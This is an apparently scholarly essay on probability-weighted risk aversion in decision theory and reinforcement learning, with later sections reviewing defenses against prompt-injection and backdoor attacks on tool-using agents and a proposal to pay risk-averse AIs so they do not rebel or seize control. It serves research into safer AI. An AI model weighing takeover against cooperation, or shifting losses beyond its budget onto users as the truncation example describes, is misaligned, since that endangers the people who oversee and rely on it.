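An agent can apply h once, to the 9.5% risk over the whole run, or it can work backward from the last step, replacing the rest of the run with its value at each point and applying h to the next step's risk. With linear utility, the second method gives the loss a total weight of 1 − (1 − h(0.00001))^10,000. The parameters below are the same as earlier, with α = 5% for CVaR.

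| Weighting function | Weight on the catastrophe, whole run | Weight on the catastrophe, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 18% | 18% |
| Wang | 21% | 57% |
| Tversky–Kahneman | 17% | 97% |
| Prelec, from the best outcome | 20% | 99.6% |
| Square root | 31% | almost 100% |
| Prelec, from the worst outcome | 17% | almost 100% |
| CVaR | 100% | 86% |

If the agents receive L/4 in advance for the task, most of the inverse-S agents accept it when they weight the probability of catastrophe over the whole run, but refuse it when they weight the probability at each step. Prelec's function in the sixth row turns a chance of 1 in 100,000 into about 1 in 134, so an agent that weights each step treats a catastrophe within 10,000 steps as almost certain.

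The two methods agree exactly for the quadratic function, which can be read as taking the worse of two draws, because the chance that two runs both survive is the same whether we square the survival probability at each step or at the end. Only functions of the form 1 − (1 − p)^k have this property for every run length and probability.

Dividing a run into finer steps increases the disagreement. If the total probability P stays fixed while the number of steps grows, the step-by-step weight approaches 1 − (1 − P)^h′(0). This limit is 86% for CVaR, whose slope at zero is 20, and 100% for any function with an infinite slope at zero. An agent that applies such a function at every step will therefore refuse a task if its description divides it into enough steps.

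One advantage of stepwise weighting is that the agent has no reason to abandon a plan, because it already takes its later choices into account when it values its options at each step. Weighting the whole run does not guarantee this.

### Plans that come apart

Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of developing a fault. If it does, the agent can repair it for 150 or leave it alone and face a 10% chance of losing 1,000. The agent follows DT with h(p) = 2p − p².

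Before anyone knows whether there is a fault, a plan to repair means a 10% chance of losing 150, a weighted loss of h(0.1) × 150 = 28.5. A plan to leave the fault alone means a 1% chance of losing 1,000, a weighted loss of 19.9, so the agent plans not to repair. Once the fault appears, leaving it alone means a 10% chance of losing 1,000, a weighted loss of h(0.1) × 1,000 = 190. The agent now prefers to repair the fault, at a certain loss of 150.

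The agent learned only that the fault had occurred, and its goals stayed the same. It reversed its preference because the weight it gives an outcome depends on how that outcome ranks among everything that might happen, and the fault ruled out the 90% of cases in which all went well. An EU agent can't reverse in this way, because removing a branch that both plans share scales the difference between their expected utilities without changing its sign.

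A trader who knows this can make money from the agent through a sequence of trades that philosophers call a money pump. Suppose the agent starts with a contract that commits it to the repair. It prefers the other plan, so it pays 5 to cancel. If the fault appears, it pays for the repair after all. In every case it ends up 5 worse off than if it had kept the contract.

Defenders of rank-dependent models have three main replies.

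- The agent can plan resolutely. It chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out, leaving the fault alone even though it would now prefer the repair. It then has no reason to pay anyone.
- It can look ahead, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice. It foresees that it will repair any fault, so canceling the contract is worthless to it and the trader earns nothing. But it will now pay up to 8.6 to have the repair option taken away.
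- It can weight its whole life. When the fault appears, it still counts the 90% chance it has already lived through as part of the gamble, so its present valuation agrees with its original plan.

Paying to lose an option looks bad because the agent could have followed the same plan for free. But the agent doesn't have to pay. If it declines to bind itself and later repairs the fault, it hasn't taken a sure loss, since leaving the fault alone might have lost it 1,000. *Risk aversion and the long run* (Thoma 2019) makes the same point about a series of favorable bets. Avoiding a sure loss rules out some combinations of choices, but it doesn't require full resolution.

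The reply that appeals to whole lives has a different drawback. It implies that two agents with the same faulty machine and the same prospects may choose differently because of dangers that one of them escaped years ago. Someone who thinks that only the future matters to a choice will find this hard to accept.

### The case for risk-weighting

Buchak's defense starts from the claim that an agent pursuing its goals under uncertainty needs to know how much it wants each outcome and how likely each act makes that outcome. In Buchak's view, knowing this does not settle how far a better chance of a good result should make up for a worse guaranteed minimum. As Thoma describes the theory, the weighting function represents how an agent structures the attainment of its goals, and people may reasonably differ in prudence without differing in what they want or believe.

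The usual argument for judging a gamble by its average outcome relies on many trials, over which results tend toward the average. An agent that faces the gamble once gets only one of its outcomes. This objection is strongest for catastrophes that can happen only once, because no later trials can make up the loss. We also can't move the agent's caution into its utility function, because that would describe the loss as worse than the agent thinks it is.

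The machine example shows that the defense has to give up event-wise dominance, the principle that an option is at least as good overall if it is at least as good given every event in some division of the possibilities. The agent prefers to repair if a fault occurs, and the two plans are identical if none occurs, yet overall it prefers the plan without repairs. Buchak can answer that the principle assumes what is in dispute, because an agent that cares about how spread out its possible outcomes are has to consider all the events together, and its preferences within each event don't reflect that spread.

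I find this answer consistent

 with the rest of the theory, but it won't persuade anyone who regards event-wise dominance as part of what it means to choose well. Buchak takes up Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss, in *Replies to Commentators* (2017).

### Does the long run make risk-weighting pointless?

The long-run arguments are about whether Buchak's theory, if we accept it, ever changes what an agent does. They start from a bet that Paul Samuelson offered a colleague, with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100. The colleague refused a single bet but would have taken a hundred of them. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson called this a fallacy and proved that an EU agent that refuses the single bet at every relevant level of wealth must also refuse the series.

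A DT agent with h(p) = 2p − p² agrees with the colleague. It values one bet at −25 and a hundred at about 4,155 (Thoma's paper gives 4,004.56, which is slightly too low). The series becomes attractive at three bets, and as the number of bets grows, the value per bet approaches the mean of 50.

Thoma turns this apparent success into an objection. Everyone faces a long series of risky choices, and a rational agent should try to choose as it would if it considered them all together. If it is also resolute, it will accept nearly every small favorable gamble, just as an EU agent with the same utilities would. If the agent may instead frame its choices as narrowly as it likes, the same weighting function permits almost any behavior and no longer describes a steady attitude to risk.

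Stefánsson (2020), in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, reaches the opposite prediction by rejecting resolute choice. Suppose the colleague learns each result before the next bet. On the last day only one bet remains, and the colleague refuses it. The day before, the colleague foresees this and refuses too, and so on back to the first day. Stefánsson compares the colleague's successive selves to herders who ruin a shared pasture, because each self chooses rationally but together they lose the series of bets that all of them wanted.

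This argument works only if the last bet is unattractive, which for a DT agent depends on having no other risks. If the agent with h(p) = 2p − p² also faces a normally distributed background risk with a standard deviation above about $90, it accepts the last bet, and therefore all the others. So for small stakes, Thoma's conclusion holds for this agent even without resolute choice.

Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, proves that rank-dependent agents with continuous weighting functions agree with expected value when a choice is combined with enough other gambles. But for any fixed number of other gambles, high enough stakes restore the disagreement, so the agreement doesn't extend to catastrophes. For example, ten thousand coin tosses that each pay 0 or 2 have a total standard deviation of only 100. With those tosses in the background, the quadratic agent still pays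 1.999 times the expected loss to remove a rare loss of 100,000.

Convergence can also be far slower than Wilkinson's example suggests. In that example, an agent chooses between curing one person of blindness for certain and a 1% chance of curing 101. Wilkinson reports that an agent with r(p) = p², Buchak's form of the quadratic function, prefers the risky option once it repeats the choice 11 times. But 11 attempts have only about a 10% chance of any success, which this agent weights at about 1%. It therefore values the 11 attempts at about 1.1 cures, compared with 11 certain cures from the safe option. Under the formula, the agent switches at about 320,000 repetitions.

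Rare losses average out slowly for the same reason. Suppose an agent faces the 1-in-100,000 catastrophe at every step and the losses add up. If the quadratic agent weights the total loss over the whole run, it would give up 1.91 times the expected loss to remove the risk from 10,000 steps, 1.52 times for 100,000 steps, and 1.06 times for 10 million steps, over which it expects 100 catastrophes. The averaging argument doesn't apply if the first catastrophe ends the run, because the losses then can't add up over a long series.

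The same limit applies to public policy. Stefánsson argues in *Longtermism and social risk-taking* that a planner who considers society's future risks together should favor some policies that look too risky in isolation. That is reasonable for policies whose failures a society can absorb and offset, but if a policy ended the society, there would be no later policies to offset the loss.

Thoma's objection about framing remains serious for some weighting functions. Prelec's function, applied to probabilities cumulated from the worst outcome, multiplies the probability of the catastrophe by about 750 if the agent considers one step and by 1.8 if it considers the whole run. The quadratic function multiplies it by 2.0 and 1.9 respectively. Framing therefore makes little difference to how an agent with the quadratic function treats a rare catastrophe, but an agent with Prelec's function has no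 settled attitude until someone specifies the length of the plan.

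## Reinforcement-learning agents trained on weighted outcomes

Unlike the agents in the examples so far, a reinforcement-learning agent does not start out knowing the possible outcomes or their probabilities. It is a program that acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its choices to raise its return, which is the sum of the rewards over the rest of the run, usually with later rewards discounted. Before it can apply a weighting function h, it has to learn how its returns are distributed. Errors in that learning can make its attitude to risk differ from the one its designers chose.

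### From averages to quantiles

Ordinary reinforcement learning stores one number for each action in each state, the average return. A risk-neutral agent needs only this average, but it doesn't distinguish a sure 0 from a coin toss for ±1,000. Distributional reinforcement learning, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2017, learns the whole distribution of returns. Their method fixed a list of possible returns and learned a probability for each. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a later method, QR-DQN, instead fixes the cumulative probabilities and learns the return at each one. These returns are quantiles. For example, the agent's return falls below the 10% quantile in 10% of cases. Implicit quantile networks (IQN), from 2018, take any cumulative probability as an input and estimate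 the return there.

Quantiles suit a DT agent because its weights attach to ranks, and quantiles are returns in rank order. Suppose a network estimates K quantiles, z₁ to z_K, at the cumulative probabilities (k − ½)/K. Each quantile then stands for an equal slice of probability, and the weighted value of an action is

Σ [h(k/K) − h((k − 1)/K)] z_k

The agent can also draw cumulative probabilities at random, more often where h is steep, and average the quantiles at those probabilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this rule, which in the notation used here is to draw with density h′. For h(p) = 2p − p², the agent picks two random numbers between 0 and 1 and uses the lower one.

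Aviv Tamar and colleagues showed in 2015 how to train a policy (a rule for choosing actions) directly on CVaR and related measures, and Vaidanis and Kountouris mention that researchers have also applied cumulative prospect theory to reinforcement learning. But learning the distribution of returns doesn't make an agent cautious, because distributional methods typically still maximize the expected return, as *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) points out. The designer has to add the weighting separately.

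### One choice and one update

Suppose an agent keeps four quantiles for each action, at cumulative probabilities of 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%. With h(p) = 2p − p², their weights are 0.4375, 0.3125, 0.1875 and 0.0625.

| Action | Estimated quantiles | Plain average | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 4.63 |
| Risky | −10, 8, 11, 15 | 6 | 1.13 |

A risk-neutral agent picks the risky action, and the DT agent picks the safe one.

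Agents in training sometimes take other actions to gather information, so suppose this one tries the risky action. It receives a reward of 1 and arrives in a new state, where the action it would choose next has quantiles of −20, 0, 10 and 20. Multiplying these by a discount factor of 0.9 and adding the reward gives targets of −17, 1, 10 and 19 for the return of the risky action.

Each quantile now moves by the step size times the difference between its cumulative probability and the share of targets below it. With a step size of 1, the lowest quantile moves by 0.125 − 0.25 = −0.125, because one target in four lies below it. The four estimates become −10.125, 7.875, 10.875 and 15.125. A quantile stops moving when the share of targets below it matches its cumulative probability.

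The size of this step does not depend on the distance to the target. A target of −17,000 would also lower the bottom quantile by 0.125, so the agent needs many more updates to learn how bad a catastrophe is than to learn that something worse than −10 can happen. Most networks use a version called the quantile Huber loss, which makes the step proportional to the distance when the distance is small, but this does not fix the problem with large losses.

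The agent uses the weighting function h only to choose its next action. If it uses h during training, its quantiles describe a future in which it keeps choosing by h, so it is the look-ahead agent from the faulty-machine example. If it trains with risk-neutral choices and its designers switch on h afterward, its quantiles describe a future in which it is cautious for one step and risk-neutral after that.

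### A test with simulated vehicles

*Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested several weightings on a simulated boat that had to reach a goal among obstacles and vortices it could not sense. The study compared a standard IQN, trained with risk-neutral choices, with one whose quantile weights varied randomly between decisions early in training and then moved toward equality. The table gives success rates in the hardest setting, with ten obstacles and eight vortices.

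| How the agent weights quantiles after training | Standard training | Varied weights in training |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 25% only | 17.3% | 8.7% |
| Worst 50% only | 43.3% | 82.7% |
| Worst 75% only | 67.3% | 81.3% |
| All equally | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| Worst weights near equal ones | not tested | 86.7% |

Strong pessimism made the boat less safe. After the varied training, 90.7% of runs ended in a collision or outside the permitted area when the agent considered only the worst quarter of returns, compared with 18.0% when it weighted all returns equally. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the discarded quantiles. The switch to strong pessimism after training probably contributed too, because both networks had learned mostly from risk-neutral or nearly risk-neutral choices.

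The last row shows their own rule. For each action, the agent finds the least favorable quantile weights within a set distance of equal weights, and then picks the action with the best result. The rule scored four percentage points higher than equal weights, but each figure comes from only three sets of 50 layouts and varied by several points between sets. With an indoor drone, the rule reached 84.3% and equal weights 84.0%. Most of the improvement over the standard network therefore came from the training, and these tasks provide only weak support for pessimistic choices.

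The rule is not a version of DT, because the least favorable weights depend on the size of the returns as well as their ranks. But for a single possible loss, it acts like a weighting function with an infinite slope at zero. With the distance Zhang and colleagues used for the boat, the exact rule gives a 1% chance of loss a weight of 2.1% and a 1 in 10,000 chance a weight of about 1 in 435.

### CVaR from the tail to the kink

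Most risk-averse reinforcement learning uses CVaR, for which h(p) = min(p/α, 1). With α = 5%, h rises with a slope of 20 until p reaches 5%, then stays at 1. Each gamble in the next table has an expected loss of 10.

| Gamble | Largest fee to avoid it | Sure-avoidance multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 1% chance of losing 1,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 5% chance of losing 200 | 200 | 20 |
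| 10% chance of losing 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 50% chance of losing 20 | 20 | 2 |

Up to a probability of α, the multiple stays at 1/α, however the risk is made up. The premium for splitting a loss again solves h(ε − μ) = ½h(2ε). As long as 2ε is at most α, both sides lie on the straight part of h, and

(ε − μ)/α = ½ × 2ε/α, so μ = 0

The agent is therefore indifferent between a 2% chance of losing 500 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Concentrating the loss further, into a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million, would make no difference to the agent.

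At p = α the slope of h falls from 1/α to zero. This is the kink that makes the attitude to probability first-order, by Theorem 5.2 of Eeckhoudt and Laeven, and gambles C and D give the size of the premium. With p₀ = α, the condition h(p₀ − μ) = ½[h(p₀ − ε) + h(p₀ + ε)] becomes

(α − μ)/α = ½[(α − ε)/α + 1], so μ = ε/2

The premium is ε/2, half the probability moved, for any α. For a kink where the slope drops from L to R, the same steps give μ ≈ ½ε(1 − R/L). A concave kink can't produce a premium above ε/2, so CVaR's is the largest possible.

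The agent also ignores how far the probability of a loss exceeds α. With α at 5%, it values a coin toss for ±1,000 at −1,000, because losses make up all of the worst 5% of outcomes. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 90% doesn't change that value.

CVaR has a first-order attitude to probability only at its tail level α, where its weighting function has a kink. Designers usually set α at a few percent or more, far above the probability of a rare catastrophe. Moving the kink to one in a million would require setting α to one in a million, and the agent would then value avoiding any rarer loss at a million times the expected loss.

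The straight part of h also affects which policies an agent learns. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, consider a policy that gets the best possible return x* except with some probability below α. They prove that its CVaR is then

(mean return − (1 − α)x*)/α

If two policies both fail this rarely and share the same x*, the one with the higher mean also has the higher CVaR, so training on CVaR ranks them as risk-neutral training would. A precaution that doesn't lower the return when all goes well, such as a choice between two ways of failing, therefore gets no extra weight. The multiple of 20 affects the ranking only when a precaution also lowers the return in the good cases. Lowering both the mean and the best return by c reduces CVaR by c, while removing a risk of εℓ raises CVaR by εℓ/α.

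### Losses below the grid

If a network has N quantiles at the midpoints, the lowest is at a cumulative probability of 1/(2N), or 1 in 400 with 200 quantiles. If a catastrophe is rarer than this, the lowest quantile is an ordinary return, and the catastrophe has no effect on the agent's choices even if the network has learned every quantile perfectly.

Slightly above the limit, the opposite error occurs because the lowest quantile takes the catastrophe's value and carries the weight of a whole slice, which has a probability of 1 in 200. The next table assumes h(p) = 2p − p², 200 perfectly learned quantiles and an agent whose return is constant unless the catastrophe happens.

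| Actual chance of the loss | Chance that the grid represents | Intended multiple | Actual multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.3% | 0.5% | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.99 | 1.43 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.99 | 1.99 |

The grid also reverses the agent's attitude to splitting losses near this limit. The agent gives no weight to a 0.2% chance of losing ℓ but treats a 0.4% chance of losing ℓ/2 as a 0.5% chance, so it strongly prefers the single large loss. Training on this weighted value would reward a policy for making its disasters rarer than 1 in 400, no matter how much larger they became.

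Placing more quantiles in the lower tail reduces the problem. The boat's network used 64 quantiles, so the lowest cumulative probability it could examine was 1 in 128, and it never applied the weight of 1 in 435 that its rule should have given to a 1 in 10,000 loss. A CVaR agent with α = 5% can put all 64 quantiles in the worst 5% of outcomes, which lowers the limit to 1 in 2,560. An IQN can examine any cumulative probability, but if it draws 64 at random, only about 6% of its decisions include one below 0.1%. The accuracy of its estimates at such low probabilities also depends on its training data.

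### Losses missing from the data

An agent that sees 1,000 independent samples has a 37% chance of never seeing a 1-in-1,000 event (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). For a 1-in-10,000 event, the chance is 90%. When the event is missing from the sample, its empirical probability is 0, and no weighting function helps because h(0) = 0.

When the event does appear, the agent tends to overestimate its frequency. The estimated probability is still correct on average, but its weight may not be. With the quadratic function, the average weight after 1,000 samples is within 0.1% of the intended one. With the square root, it is only 77% of the intended weight for a 1-in-1,000 event and 31% for a 1-in-10,000 event, because seeing an event twice rather than once adds relatively little to its weight. Estimating probabilities from samples therefore reduces caution about rare losses most under the functions that should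 produce the most caution.

CVaR has a related difficulty. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the effective sample size for the CVaR gradient, which is used to update the policy, as the tail share α times the number of runs. A batch of 1,000 runs therefore contains about 50 useful ones if α is 5%, and one if α is 0.1%.

An agent can also underestimate a rare loss after experiencing it. Suppose an agent tracks its average loss by moving its estimate 1% of the way toward each new result. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 has an expected loss of 1. Each time the loss occurs, the estimate jumps by about 10, then falls back below 1 about 230 trials later. Since the losses are 1,000 trials apart on average, the estimate is too low nearly four-fifths of the time, although it is correct on average.

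### Learning from experience in language models

Language models that learn from a list of past results can forget much faster. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small and long-outdated models, choose 100 times between a sure 0 and a gamble. The gamble paid 1 with probability 90% and lost 10 otherwise, so it lost 0.1 on average. After each choice, the models learned what both options had paid.

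The models took the gamble in 74% to 90% of rounds, depending on the model and how it received the history. People in the same task took it in 71%. The rare loss came up about ten times in 100 rounds, so few of these choices can be due to never having seen it. A fondness for gambling alone doesn't explain the models' choices either. In a mirror-image task, where the gamble usually lost 1 but won 10 in a tenth of rounds, they took it in only 14% to 49% of rounds, even though its average payoff was now positive.

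The models mostly chose whatever had worked in the previous round. In the losing gamble, this rule matched 81% to 98% of their choices and 67% of people's. The models avoided the gamble right after a loss of 10, but most of the effect was gone one round later. People reacted more slowly, and their caution rose again as more rounds passed without a loss.

Newer models differ in how much their choices depend on the way a gamble is presented. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) offered 20 models the same gambles in two forms, either with the odds stated or as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Models trained for mathematical reasoning, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, stayed close to maximizing the average payoff in both forms. Conversational models changed their choices a great deal when they had to infer the odds from a list. Comparisons between versions of the same open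 model suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of this difference.

This makes simple recency a less likely problem for current reasoning models. The sampling problem remains, since even a perfect reasoner can't infer a rare loss from a list that doesn't include it.

### Losses the agent does not have to bear

Some losses never enter an agent's return because its run ends first. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that must stop once a budget reaches zero. If an agent with a budget of 10 causes a loss of 100, its return falls by only 10, and the person it works for may have to cover the rest.

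In their example, the budget is a user's satisfaction with an AI assistant. A moderate answer gains 10 with a 90% probability and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer gains 10 with a 95% probability and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. If the budget is 10 and one round remains, the assistant counts each loss as 10. The averages become 8 and 9, so it gives the detailed answer.

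A weighting function doesn't correct this choice. With h(p) = 2p − p², the moderate answer has a value of 4.3 and the detailed answer −0.7 under the true losses, but the values are 6.2 and 8.1 under the truncated losses, so the agent still chooses the detailed answer. Truncation changes the utility function by making every loss above the budget equally bad. If half the loss exceeds the budget, d(ℓ/2) equals d(ℓ), and the limit of μ/ε under smooth weighting is −1, which means the agent will accept almost twice the probability of the full loss to avoid the split.

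When more rounds remain, the same budget constraint can make the agent more cautious than its designers intended, because it earns no further rewards once its budget runs out. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the agent's attitude to risk depends on its budget and the time remaining, even though its stated goal stays risk-neutral.

### Finding rare losses

Designers with a simulator can use importance sampling, which means making disasters common in the simulator and correcting for this afterward. For example, they can raise the chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 10% and count each one as a hundredth of a disaster. Then 1,000 runs contain about 100 disasters instead of one, and the typical error in the estimated probability falls from about 100% to under 10%. But the designers have to supply the true probability. If they think it is 0.1% and it is really 1%, the agent learns a tenth of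 the right weight.

Bourigault and colleagues use a more selective method to measure the CVaR of a fixed policy. It requires a system that an evaluator can restart from any state. They use a short trial run to estimate how much the uncertainty at each state and action affects the final CVaR, then take the remaining samples where the effect is largest. In CliffWalking, a standard test in which an agent walks along a cliff edge, this reduced the mean squared error by 41% compared with sampling according to how often the policy visits each state, and by 76% compared with using complete runs.

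The trial run can miss the rare outcome too. In six-step workflows where a language model reviews its own answers, the method had 1.4 to 1.8 times the error of uniform sampling for two of the six models. Bourigault and colleagues then split the samples between the influential states and the frequently visited ones, which reduced the error to 6–9% of uniform sampling's.

They also tested whether focusing on the tail was better than focusing on the mean. On multiple-choice questions with heavy penalties for confident mistakes, focusing on the tail was clearly better in 23 of 24 settings. On questions about financial reports, it was never clearly better and was clearly worse in 15 of 16 settings. This fits their theorem, because CVaR moves with the mean when failures are rarer than α, and the mean is easier to estimate.

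Another remedy is to extrapolate from moderately bad results to the worst ones. Extreme value theory shows that, for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold follow a known family of curves, the generalized Pareto distributions. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and Pérez Mendoza and Godin's *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) both build on this result. Pérez Mendoza and Godin train neural networks on the fitted tail.

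Suppose losses exceed a threshold u in 5% of 1,000 runs, by 100 on average. Those 50 runs then help to estimate the average loss in the worst 0.1%, where the direct method would use only one run. If the excesses follow an exponential curve, the estimate is u + 100(1 + ln 50), or u + 491. With the same average excess but a heavier tail (a shape parameter of 0.4), it is u + 1,045. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a tail shape inferred from 50 points, and it can't account for a disaster whose cause is absent from all of them.

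Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained agents to hedge an option on a share that occasionally jumps in price, with the aim of reducing the worst 0.1% of losses. On 100,000 ordinary price paths, agents trained with the fitted tail had the same average hedging error as agents trained with the direct method. On 3,000 paths selected for extreme payoffs, the average error was 10.03 with the fitted tail and 17.49 with the direct method, and the 95th percentile was 35.46 compared with 49.22. The fitted tail kept its advantage when they varied the number of training paths from 50,000 to 400,000.

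However, they chose the extreme paths by what the option would pay without any hedging, rather than by the worst 0.1% of an agent's own results, which was the training objective. In a separate comparison on that objective, the fitted tail led to faster and steadier progress at first, but the two methods were about equal after 20 of the 50 rounds of training. The result on extreme paths supports using a fitted tail where extreme price moves are the main concern, but it is weaker evidence that the method reduces CVaR itself.

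### A shared limit for language-model agents

The same ideas have reached agents that use language models to carry out tasks in several steps, calling tools such as email or a web browser along the way. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, give such an agent one risk budget for the whole task. Before each step, their system, TAS, proceeds as follows:

1. It samples several possible results of the proposed action.
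2. It gives each result a risk cost, using fixed rules and a language model's judgment.
3. It averages the costs above the 95th percentile, with more weight on the highest.
4. It compares this figure with what remains of the budget.

If the figure is too high, TAS rejects the action and tries another. After repeated failures, it ends the task with a safe reply. Each completed step uses up part of the budget, so a risky early step leaves less for later ones.

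Pan and colleagues tested TAS against attackers who try to make an agent do something harmful. A direct prompt injection puts the attacker's instructions in the request itself, and an indirect one puts them in material the agent reads. A backdoor attack plants a hidden trigger in the agent's examples. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

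| Attack | No defense | Best other defense | TAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 76.9% | 63.9% | 45.2% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 48.6% | 46.0% | 29.7% |
| Backdoor | 85.2% | 63.6% | 35.2% |

The agents succeeded at about the same share of ordinary tasks with TAS (63.6%) as without it (61.8%). On AgentDojo, another test of attacks on agents that use tools, TAS reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.5% to 3.9% for GPT-4o and from 6.8% to 1.4% for GPT-5.2.

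To test the role of the tail, Pan and colleagues replaced the tail measure with a plain average. The success rate of direct attacks on GPT-5.2 rose from 48.4% to 77.8%, which is higher than the 69.8% rate with no defense. The averaged version was also worse than no defense for GPT-4o and Qwen2. A filter that only blocks risky steps shouldn't help attackers, so something else must have differed between the versions, and the comparison probably overstates what the tail measure contributes.

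If the system samples K results per step and K is less than 20, only the worst result falls in the worst 5%, so the tail measure equals that result. Its average equals a DT valuation with h(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is the quadratic function when K = 2. In sets of ten samples, a failure with a 1% chance appears about 10% of the time, and one with a 1 in 100,000 chance appears in about 1 in 10,000 sets.

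These experiments involve attacks that succeed often, and their results don't apply to rare accidents. Each check covers only the next step, and the budget shrinks only after a cost has occurred. In the earlier task, with 10,000 steps and a 1 in 100,000 risk at each, nearly every check would find nothing and the budget would stay intact, but the chance of a catastrophe during the run would still be close to 9.5%.

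## Language models trained to be risk-averse

TAS checks a model's actions from outside without changing its preferences. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill instead propose training the preferences themselves, so that AI systems get diminishing marginal utility from resources such as money and computing time.

The proposal is a safeguard against a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend. Suppose an AI cares only about making paperclips. If it pursues this goal openly, people will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by trying to seize control. Thornley and MacAskill would pay it a wage that it forfeits if it rebels. It could spend the wage as it likes, subject to safety checks. A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would need a wage of more than half the universe to cooperate,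 but a risk-averse AI might settle for a few hundred dollars.

### The price of cooperation

Thornley and MacAskill recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which several EU agents in earlier examples had. They write the utility function as

U(w) = 1 − e^(−aw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay. In their main example, a is 0.01.

Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of bringing the AI a prize W and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If the AI cooperates, it expects people to keep their promise and pay it x with a probability of only 51%. It cooperates if

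0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5(1 − e^(−0.01W))

The right side stays below 0.5 however large W is, so any x above 100 ln 51, or about $393.20, is enough. Thornley and MacAskill give the figure as $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

For a very large prize, the required offer is (1/a) ln(q/(q − s)), where s is the chance of success and q is the chance of payment. If the AI is 90% sure of being paid, $81 is enough. If it is only 50.1% sure, the required offer rises to $622, and at 50% or below no offer works once the prize is large enough.

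### Why they don't weight the probabilities

An agent with linear utility and weighted probabilities values cooperation at [1 − h(0.49)]x and rebellion at [1 − h(0.5)]W. With h(p) = 2p − p², these values are 0.2601x and 0.25W, so the agent cooperates only if the offer x exceeds 96% of the prize W. The next table compares the smallest offers that secure cooperation. The RDU agent in the table combines this h with the CARA utility function.

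| Prize for successful rebellion | Risk-neutral | DT | CARA | RDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $980 | $961 | $393 | $325 |
| $1 million | $980,000 | $961,000 | $393 | $325 |
| $10 billion | $9.8 billion | $9.6 billion | $393 | $325 |

Stronger pessimism doesn't solve the problem. The DT agent's price for the $10 billion prize would fall to $394 only if the agent valued every gamble at the expected worst outcome of about 861 independent draws. It would then value a 99% chance of $1,000 at 17 cents, and its price would still grow in proportion to the prize.

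The last column shows that the price stays low because utility is bounded above. Adding probability weighting lowers the price slightly. The bound is therefore an argument against linear utility, and the case against RDU needs a different argument.

Weighting functions that reach 1 before p does are an exception. Under CVaR with a tail level between 49% and 50%, rebellion is worth nothing and cooperation is worth something, so any payment is enough to make the agent prefer cooperation. But with the usual 5% tail, both options are worth nothing, so no payment is enough.

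Developers of language models use CVaR to try to make rare harmful answers less common. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, RA-RLHF, that trains a model to improve its worst-scoring answers at one fixed risk level. It also introduces a model whose risk level users can adjust without retraining. The result for the 5% tail is not a criticism of these methods, because they don't give the model an attitude to its own resources.

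Thornley and MacAskill give three further reasons for CARA. The first is that a CARA agent's choices don't depend on independent background risks. Adding such a risk to every option multiplies each option's expected value of e^(−aw) by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. Among EU agents, only CARA and risk-neutral ones have this property. A trainer can therefore tell which choice is correct without knowing what the AI owns, what it expects to earn, or whether it counts the money of other copies as its own. These things matter a great deal for a DT agent, because background risk can nearly eliminate its risk premium for a small coin toss.

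The second reason is that a CARA agent accepts the same gambles however rich it gets, whereas an agent with logarithmic utility takes larger gambles as its wealth grows.

The third is stability under reflection. A CARA agent satisfies the axioms of EU, so it avoids the money pumps that RDU agents can be vulnerable to. If it would refuse each of several independent bets, it would also refuse all of them together, so facing many choices gives it no reason to become risk-neutral. The same holds when many copies of a model each face one choice, which is more realistic for an AI than for a person.

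The stability argument is probably the weakest of the three, because an RDU agent that looks ahead or sticks to its plans can also avoid a sure loss. And an AI might abandon CARA for reasons unrelated to money pumps. Thornley and MacAskill grant that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe seems unwise to us.

### First-order in probability, second-order in stakes

The AI has a first-order attitude to probability (Theorem 5.1) and a second-order attitude to small stakes, like any EU agent with smooth, curved utility.

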